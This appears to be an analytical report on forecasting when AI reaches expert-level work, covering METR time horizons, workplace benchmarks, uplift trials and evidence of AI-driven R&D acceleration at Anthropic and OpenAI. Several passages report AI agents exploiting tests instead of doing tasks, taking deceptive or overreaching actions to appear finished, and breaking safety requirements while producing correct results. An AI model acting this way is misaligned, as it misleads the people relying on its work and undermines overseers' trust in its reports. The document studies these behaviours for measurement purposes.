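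Between March and September 2026, a 16-hour horizon would have grown to about 31 hours on the slowest trend, 45 on the middle one and 67 on the fastest. The working week reported for Astra, an early check on these trends, is closest to the middle figure. The record so far makes it plausible, and on the middle trend likely, that by the end of 2027 a model will complete about half of month-long tasks of the kind METR uses. For a forecast of "within a year or two", it is harder to judge how well success on these tasks would carry over to experts' work.

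### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

METR has the least evidence on the longest tasks, which is where the extrapolation starts. Its January test had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. It also warned that the trend was sensitive to the mix of tasks. Once a model can solve most of the hardest tasks, the test can't reliably show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR therefore considers measurements above 16 hours on this test unreliable.

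The problem was already visible with Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 61 hours. That is a difference of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at the middle rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement was. Lee concluded in April that the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. That is less likely now that a test with longer tasks also gives a doubling time of under four months, though METR has again had to estimate how long people would need for the new tasks.

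How METR scores cheating has an even larger effect on the numbers. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and found that it had sometimes exploited the test instead of doing the task. Counting those runs as failures gives the model a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, slightly below that of Opus 4.6. Counting them as successes gives a horizon of over 270 hours, well over a month of working hours. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the middle rate.

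Neither way of counting is quite right. A model that found a loophole might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure could understate its ability. But an employer who asked for a working program gets nothing from a model that only fooled the grader, so the lower figure is the better measure of useful work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to finish them or appear to. If cheating is more common on harder tasks, it will distort the longest horizons most.

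### Whose time METR measures

METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person who is new to it, and a top expert may be much faster. When METR had outside contractors make changes to its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, according to chrisg777's notes on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview's 16 hours, someone who knew the software well would need between about 50 minutes and 3 hours to do the work.

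At the middle rate, closing a gap of that size takes 9 to 17 months, so AI could do a month of an established specialist's work roughly a year after the dates in the table. But part of the gap is familiarity with the software, and a model might make up for some of that by reading the code and its history very quickly.

Witkin attacks the human times more directly in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that METR used a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that we can learn "almost nothing" from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The small sample is a good reason to distrust the exact length of any horizon, but a weaker reason to distrust the rate of growth. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be three times too long as well, but the doubling time would be the same and a date on the middle trend would move by only about six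 months. The error would have to grow with task length to produce a false trend. That could have happened, since METR estimated most of the longest times instead of measuring them.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a method similar to METR's to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, not far from recent estimates for METR's tasks, but a 50% horizon of 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure. The doubling time seems to carry over between these two kinds of computer work much better than the horizon itself, so no single horizon describes what a model can do in general.

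### Tidy tasks and judgement

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Its own list of differences, which Witkin quotes, includes automatic scoring and the absence of other agents to cooperate or compete with. Few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

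To test whether this matters, METR rated its tasks for messiness. According to chrisg777, the horizon grew at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks. That somewhat supports the trend, but even the messier tasks needed a result that a program could score, so the comparison left out the work that differs most from METR's tests.

The length of task AI can complete alone varies widely with the type of work. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, a model has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. By June 2026, METR had reported that models could complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. The model can compare its version's behaviour with the original program's any number of times, and each comparison shows what remains to be fixed. In the same report, METR found that agents were much weaker at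 work that requires strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary's actions.

The November results include a more direct test of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers mark them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR routinely designs evaluations, and designing a good one can take much less than a month. A model with a working-week horizon on software can therefore still fail at a much shorter job when nobody can specify a good answer in advance.

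These tests are small and have few judges, and a researcher might be a strict judge. Still, the results are consistent with records of actual research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, though that was up from 23% in March.

Cyber security is closer to METR's tasks, because a program can usually check whether an attack has worked. AISI uses a separate scale to measure the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In December 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, about twice the recent doubling times for METR's software tasks. By May 2026 new models were completing longer tasks than this trend predicted. The acceleration is therefore not confined to METR's tests, but both sets of tasks have clear goals. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary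 Across Domains?* (2025) also applies its method to self-driving and operating a computer, using data it acknowledges are less reliable. No comparable series exists for managing people, negotiating or choosing a research problem.

### Whether the trend will hold

The table of dates assumes that growth continues at a steady rate, and there are reasons to expect changes in both directions.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 largely to the expansion of reinforcement learning. Developers at first spent a small share of their computing power on it, so they could increase the amount many times over without a similar increase in the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. The essay's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps back to a doubling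 every seven months, but it allowed for faster growth if AI became useful enough to speed up the research behind the next models.

There is no sign yet of a return to the slower rate. METR's 3.6-month doubling time in November is close to the essay's figure of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025. Naam notes that five points on the capabilities index have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a rise of 15 points a year would mean a similar pace, with a doubling every four months. The two measures share some weaknesses, and Naam thinks they badly overstate what AI can do in real work. But their agreement makes it less likely that the rapid growth comes only from METR's choice of tasks.

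If growth slowed at the start of 2027, it would have a fairly small effect on when models reach a month-long horizon. A model with a 40-hour horizon would need only about two more doublings, which would take about 13 months even with a doubling time of 196 days. The future doubling time matters much more for longer tasks and higher success rates.

### A month-long task and a whole job

METR gives the model a complete task with a fixed goal and the necessary information, but a month of work in a real job is rarely so well defined. A month-long horizon on such tasks would be strong evidence that AI performs at expert level on individual software tasks. It would also let one person delegate far larger pieces of work, as long as she could tell a good result from a bad one.

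It would not meet the standard that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the best-known forecasters of rapid progress, uses for a whole occupation. He thinks an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of about a year. His earlier figure was three years, but he cut it in an April update with colleagues because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over nine doublings from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours. Those doublings would take until about June 2028 at the fastest of the three rates, April 2029 at the middle one and early 2031 at the slowest.

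## Trials and records of AI doing experts' work

METR's tests use tasks that a program can grade. In trials on real work, people who do that work or might pay for it judge the AI's output. Their verdicts depend heavily on how much of the job the AI has to do.

### Single assignments and whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI on single assignments. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, supplied work from their own jobs, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. A typical assignment takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with the human's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and several stronger models have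 appeared since.

Ties count in the AI's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. By early 2026, AI had probably passed that point on single tasks of this kind. But each comparison was with one experienced professional, and the claim about 2027 or 2028 concerns the best in each field. The score also doesn't show how bad the losing answers were. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the care and expense that went into GDPval, but calls benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

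The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The projects took the original freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on six projects (2.5%). That score is too old to describe the models of late 2026.

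The best scores on the two tests, recorded within about a month of each other, were 47.6% and 2.5%. The greater length of the freelance projects explains only part of this gap. If success fell with task length as quickly as it did for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, going from 7 hours to 29 would reduce a 48% success rate to about 22%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the type of work. A freelance project may need a video, a 3D model and a set of drawings that are all consistent, and one unusable file can make a client reject the whole project.

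### Developers with and without AI

A different kind of trial measures uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

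That trial is good evidence about early-2025 models used by people who already knew the software very well, but poor evidence about current models. It is still a reason to doubt self-reports, because developers who were this wrong about their own speed could be equally wrong about how much newer tools help.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

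Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time she needs for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her a quarter of her time overall. But if she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment can't correct this, because METR can only randomise the tasks that people submit.

Developers also started to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret. A person who supervises three two-hour tasks at once may finish them all in a little over two hours, though no single task got quicker. METR now considers its original method unreliable and is trying others, including analysing the records that coding agents leave. No randomised trial gives a reliable figure for the tools of late 2026.

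### Two unpublished research questions

AI can help a person a lot even when it is much weaker than that person. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do research themselves, in a Princeton-led study published in July 2026. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers on AI to write down their main research questions, then gave agents the questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. Most runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

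The agents did all the engineering and wrote complete papers, but the original authors rejected both. According to Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the research team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick checks on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also stopped with hours left and less than half the model budget spent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it all.

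A better harness could probably stop agents from finishing early or exceeding a page limit, but their response to criticism looks harder to fix. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of doing better experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves, a bias that GDPval's blind comparisons avoid. Major AI conferences also reject most human submissions, so rejection alone does not show that an agent is worse than a working researcher. The agents' logs are better evidence than the reviewers' verdicts because they show agents abandoning good ideas for bad reasons.

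### Persuasion and laboratory work

AI has already beaten specialists at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is expert-level performance on a single task, and it does not depend on a program that can check an answer. Researchers can still measure persuasion, however, by counting donations or asking people what they think before and after a conversation.

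Lin gave politics as one example of a field in which AI would match the best expert. Persuading a stranger in one conversation is an important part of politics, but a politician also has to choose which issues to fight over, hold a coalition together and keep people's trust for years. The experiment has little bearing on these other tasks because none of them happens in a single conversation.

The main laboratory trial tested whether AI could pass expertise on to beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of virology laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group achieved.

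Those percentages amount to about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at teaching. Still, models that did well on written biology tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Part of the skill is manual, and beginners may not notice the details they need to ask about.

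### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

Each of these trials covers a few tasks and one or two generations of models. AI companies have much more evidence from the work their own staff give to agents every day. OpenAI published a first analysis of this evidence in September 2026 and a fuller one in November, and Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that the famous charts of AI progress badly mislead people about what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving.

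Naam puts the 80% time horizon on real work inside the companies at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. For comparison, he uses each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate its time horizon on METR's tasks. He says these estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, so they must have been roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

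Naam accepts that everyone should have expected some gap, and the scenario itself included a warning that real work might lag behind benchmarks. He notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but that alone can't explain a factor of 33 or 41. He blames the way researchers build benchmarks, since a test that a program can mark will leave out the messier parts of a job.

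Rapid growth could still make the gap unimportant. Naam points out that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, which would take 28 months at one doubling every four months. Slow growth would therefore be a bigger problem for the forecasts than the gap itself. He says that between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If so, the gap is widening, and moving every date back by the same amount would not correct the forecasts.

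### What OpenAI's figures show

For its record, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would take a person, and decide whether the agent had succeeded. The September analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI's November post counts successes without human help. Besides the doubling to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, it reports a rise from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours between March and October.

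METR's method allows a rough check of Naam's argument. If tasks in the shorter group take 2.8 hours and those in the longer group take 5.7 hours (each group's midpoint on a doubling scale), drawing METR's curve through the two success rates gives these values.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
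| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The October horizon at 80% agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, although he reached his figure differently, by raising OpenAI's to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizon at 80% rose only about 30% in seven months, which also fits his account of slow growth. The horizon at 50%, however, grew 2.6-fold over the same period. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

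The 80% values are also less reliable, because they describe tasks of a few minutes but are calculated from success rates on tasks of several hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam had OpenAI's monthly series, so his estimate should be better than this one. But a small change in the data can make growth at 80% look either very slow or fairly fast.

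Some failures at short tasks may have nothing to do with the model's ability. If 15% of requests were too vague to satisfy or ran into a broken tool, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Better models would then finish many more of the long tasks, but the 80% horizon would stay low. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for such failures, and he says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

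The check supports his point about the level of ability more than his point about growth. OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of the working week reported for Astra on METR's new tasks. If it keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a month of work in about May 2029. The middle trend on METR's tasks reached that length in spring 2027. This two-year difference matters more than the dispute over 80% for predicting when AI will do an expert's job.

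### Whose time, which tasks and how much help

How much of that difference is real depends partly on whose time OpenAI's classifier estimates. Familiarity made METR's own staff 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. If OpenAI's times are those of researchers who know its systems well, familiarity could therefore account for the whole eighteenfold gap at 50% success. At 80% success, AI would still lag on real work by a factor of roughly two to seven. But OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take, and nobody timed people on the same tasks.

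Familiarity would make METR's numbers consistent with OpenAI's, but an employer who wants to replace an established specialist should use the shorter horizon.

Naam's method could also understate progress if the mix of tasks changes. OpenAI warns that its success rates depend on the tasks researchers give its agents as well as on the models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). As agents improve, researchers may give them harder problems that would take a person the same number of hours. The success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

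The mix of tasks could also have shifted towards easier work. OpenAI reported in September that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, which agents do best, had grown notably since January. In the November data, agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 72% of technical questions, but at only 25% of tasks that involved coding for the systems that run finished models. If monitoring grew from a fifth to two-fifths of the work and this kind of coding made up the rest, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI has not published success rates over time for a fixed mix of tasks, so the size and even the direction of the bias are unknown.

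Human help matters at least as much. OpenAI's September analysis found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI then changed its method, so the September and October figures aren't exactly comparable. But if that proportion still held in October, the 35% of long tasks that agents finished alone would be less than half of their successes, and the total success rate, with or without help, would be more than 70%.

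Counting only unaided successes is right for judging whether a company could do without its researchers, but it is too strict for Amodei's powerful AI, which may ask for clarification. An agent meets his standard if it asks one sensible question and then works well for six hours, but not if a researcher has to rescue it three times. A count of interventions alone doesn't distinguish clarifying questions from rescues.

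### Google's record and some very long jobs

Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show whether AI's performance on real work is falling further behind its benchmark scores. They are consistent with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. The company has automated some components of the work, but people remain involved.

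Before the model's release, Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* cited unnamed people with access to the model who said it did better on benchmarks than when staff used it. Google denied that it was underperforming, and another employee said that rigorous tests had shown no trouble with messy coding. Unnamed sources on either side are weak evidence, but Google's nine minutes may partly reflect a model that was behind its rivals at coding.

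Google has also used the same model for far longer jobs. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Argon agents are helping it translate large programs from C and C++ into Rust, including projects with more than 800,000 lines of code. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test by Epoch in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Running the model cost $251.

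An agent can complete a job that takes a person weeks and still fail at one in five requests that take nine minutes. Translating a program is a long job, but the original shows what the new version must do, and tests can catch mistakes along the way. A short request from a colleague may depend on a conversation that the agent never saw. Companies also choose which long jobs to announce, whereas Naam's figures include the ordinary failures.

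Slow growth at 80% would also be consistent with AI speeding up research. An agent that fails half the time can still help a researcher a lot if she can quickly tell when it has failed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an investigation at Anthropic in which METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI.

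### Why tests and real work diverge

Requests at work often leave out information that the person asking takes for granted. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) measured the effect of such omissions. They removed parts of the goal, constraints, inputs or context from long tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether each gap made the task fail, led to different results or did no harm. The agents could ask a simulated user questions.

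The leading models differed widely in how well they recovered. Some asked poor questions, some asked too many, and some misunderstood the answers. Each question interrupts a busy person, so the agent has to judge which gaps matter enough to ask about. A new employee faces the same problem, but after a few months she has learned what her manager usually means.

OpenAI's researchers also think they are still better than the agents at deciding what matters. They told the company that AI was worse than them at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who work on pre-training had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them doubted that the human advantage in choosing ideas would last long. Researchers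 have an interest in thinking that their judgement is hard to replace, but the two rejected papers in Kirgis's study support their view.

A test can also miss qualities that the recipient of the work cares about. METR found that software maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. A change can fix the bug but still be hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of the program, which makes later changes harder.

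Reliability matters more at work than on most tests, because an employer can't tell from an average score which results to trust. In ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday office and household tasks, researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds three times in four would pass all three runs only 42% of the time. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result also broke at least one safety requirement, which someone checking only the result would have missed.

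OpenAI's researchers have found similar trouble in much harder work, where assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). An agent can still be worth using. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and she needs half an hour to check its work. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends about 2.1 hours on average, nearly a third less.

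That calculation depends on how long the check takes. If she needed an hour and a half, she would be slightly worse off than if she had done everything herself. A lawyer who asks an agent to list the unusual clauses in a hundred contracts is in roughly the same position, because the only sure way to find a clause the agent missed is to read the contracts.

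## Evidence from inside the AI companies

The dates estimated so far assume that AI keeps improving at a steady rate. But AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so the rate could rise. If progress became twice as fast, a milestone expected in two years would arrive in one, or sooner if progress kept speeding up. Extending the old trend would then give dates that are too late, even with good data.

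The latest trends already include some of this speed-up, because companies built the newest models with a lot of help from AI. A forecast that starts from METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months therefore shouldn't add it again. Only a further speed-up would bring the forecast's dates forward. To judge whether that is likely, outsiders need to know how much of the recent progress AI has caused, but the companies hold most of the data.

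### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration.

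Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI did by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met METR often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data as too sensitive.

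METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

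### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judges that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for statistical noise but not for other ways the index could be wrong.

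The result depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. These models continue the steeper line, which makes it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue this by looking only at released models. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7x acceleration in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

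The Mythos jump is also a reason to be cautious about the index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into METR's time horizons and got about 2.9 doublings in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6, which would raise the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR's test had too few long tasks to check that figure, but the 80% horizon rose by only 1.4 doublings. The two horizons don't always move together, so this doesn't prove that the index was wrong, but it suggests that the index can show a bigger jump than a direct test of task length.

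METR gives reasons why its estimate of the acceleration may be too high. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, where AI tends to improve fastest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate for a leading company in those years was a quarter higher than Anthropic's, the acceleration falls from 1.9x to about 1.5x, and the rest of the measured acceleration is Anthropic catching up.

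Epoch's public index somewhat supports this second explanation. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score from any company rose by about 16 points a year, compared with about 15 before GPT-5, so progress in the best public models across all companies has hardly accelerated since 2025. However, the index leaves out unreleased models, which are the strongest evidence for acceleration at Anthropic. It would also show a speed-up in the second half of 2026 only after companies released the results.

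METR also lists reasons why its estimate may be too low. Some of the growth rates it examined had risen again recently, and AI was taking over more research tasks, which could speed up progress. The AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. This could still be consistent with Naam's finding that benchmarks badly overstate performance at work, because a model can be far worse at real work than its scores suggest and yet become useful quite suddenly, once it fails rarely enough to be worth supervising.

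### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before, though its compute did keep growing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess, also reported by Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), is that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. METR calls this number very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

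The 80% is AI's share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old speed, AI contributes 0.8 times the old speed. Without that contribution, Anthropic would move at 1.2 times its old speed, so AI alone speeds it up by a factor of 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation applies to both ends of METR's range.

| Total acceleration | Acceleration without AI's contribution | Effect of AI alone |
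|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x |

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even 1.7x would require people to work far faster. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps.

Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. If compute and algorithms each supplied half of the old rate of progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total rate to double. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it is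 due to AI.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power would take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months, maintaining the higher speed takes more labour. Cotra therefore estimates an uplift of perhaps 10x. She describes this as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

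The answer is very sensitive to the second assumption, the exponent on labour. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, the exponent of 0.5 in Cotra's model implies a required uplift of about 6x, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. An exponent of 0.7 lowers this to about 4x, and 0.3 raises it to about 21x. Nobody has measured this exponent well at a leading AI company. Cotra says that much more or much less than 10x is plausible. Her calculation is most useful for showing that a twofold acceleration requires an uplift well above twofold.

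### Staff who say they are twelve times as productive

Cotra notes that her 10x figure is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff who used Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, partly because people answered with little thought. Anthropic's staff use far better models than the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, so AI probably speeds them up, but they may be no better than those developers at judging by how much.

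An accurate answer could mislead too. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as meetings and waiting for experiments. If she was thinking of the first half when she answered the poll, she could honestly report 12x, even though her total output rose only 1.85-fold.

Gains in speed can also overstate gains in value, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who makes a chart in five minutes instead of an hour is working 12 times as fast, but without AI she might not have bothered with the chart. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median gain of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work, depending on how METR worded the question. They expected the gain in value to grow slowly, from 2x in March 2026 to 2.5x a year later.

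After Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research proposed a stricter definition. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts a gain as fourfold only if Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI assistance but technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considered it very unlikely that AI was already that valuable. In Cotra's model, even a real fourfold gain would only double the rate of progress in algorithms and raise the overall rate 1.5- to 1.7-fold. Anyone who doubts that AI provides a fourfold gain, even with the stronger models Anthropic has built since, therefore has reason to doubt that it has doubled the company's progress.

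Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that each of its engineers was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware noted that all the report's figures were unaudited and that Anthropic had published them days after filing to go public.

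Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to estimate how much research the extra code represented. He found that if each line was as useful and concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He stressed that this conclusion was his own and that some colleagues disagreed.

In his most pessimistic case, research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If each used to take half of a researcher's time and coding became instant, she could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code does not fit this case, so either researchers can partly replace other work with code, for instance by running many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

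The weakest part of the argument is Kwa's assumption about quality, which rules out the second explanation. One reader of Kwa's note objected that easier coding lets people try more product ideas without making each idea more likely to be good. The eightfold rise is good evidence that AI has changed how Anthropic works, but it is a poor measure of how much faster the company learns.

### Research that AI leads

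An assistant can make people much faster without being able to replace them. Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to try to measure how far Claude has gone beyond assisting. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

That is a very fast rise, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and tasks differ in importance. A quarter of a company's research tasks could be mostly routine experiments whose purpose a person has already decided. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Two widely spaced measurements are weak evidence for such a forecast, particularly if Claude took over the easiest work first.

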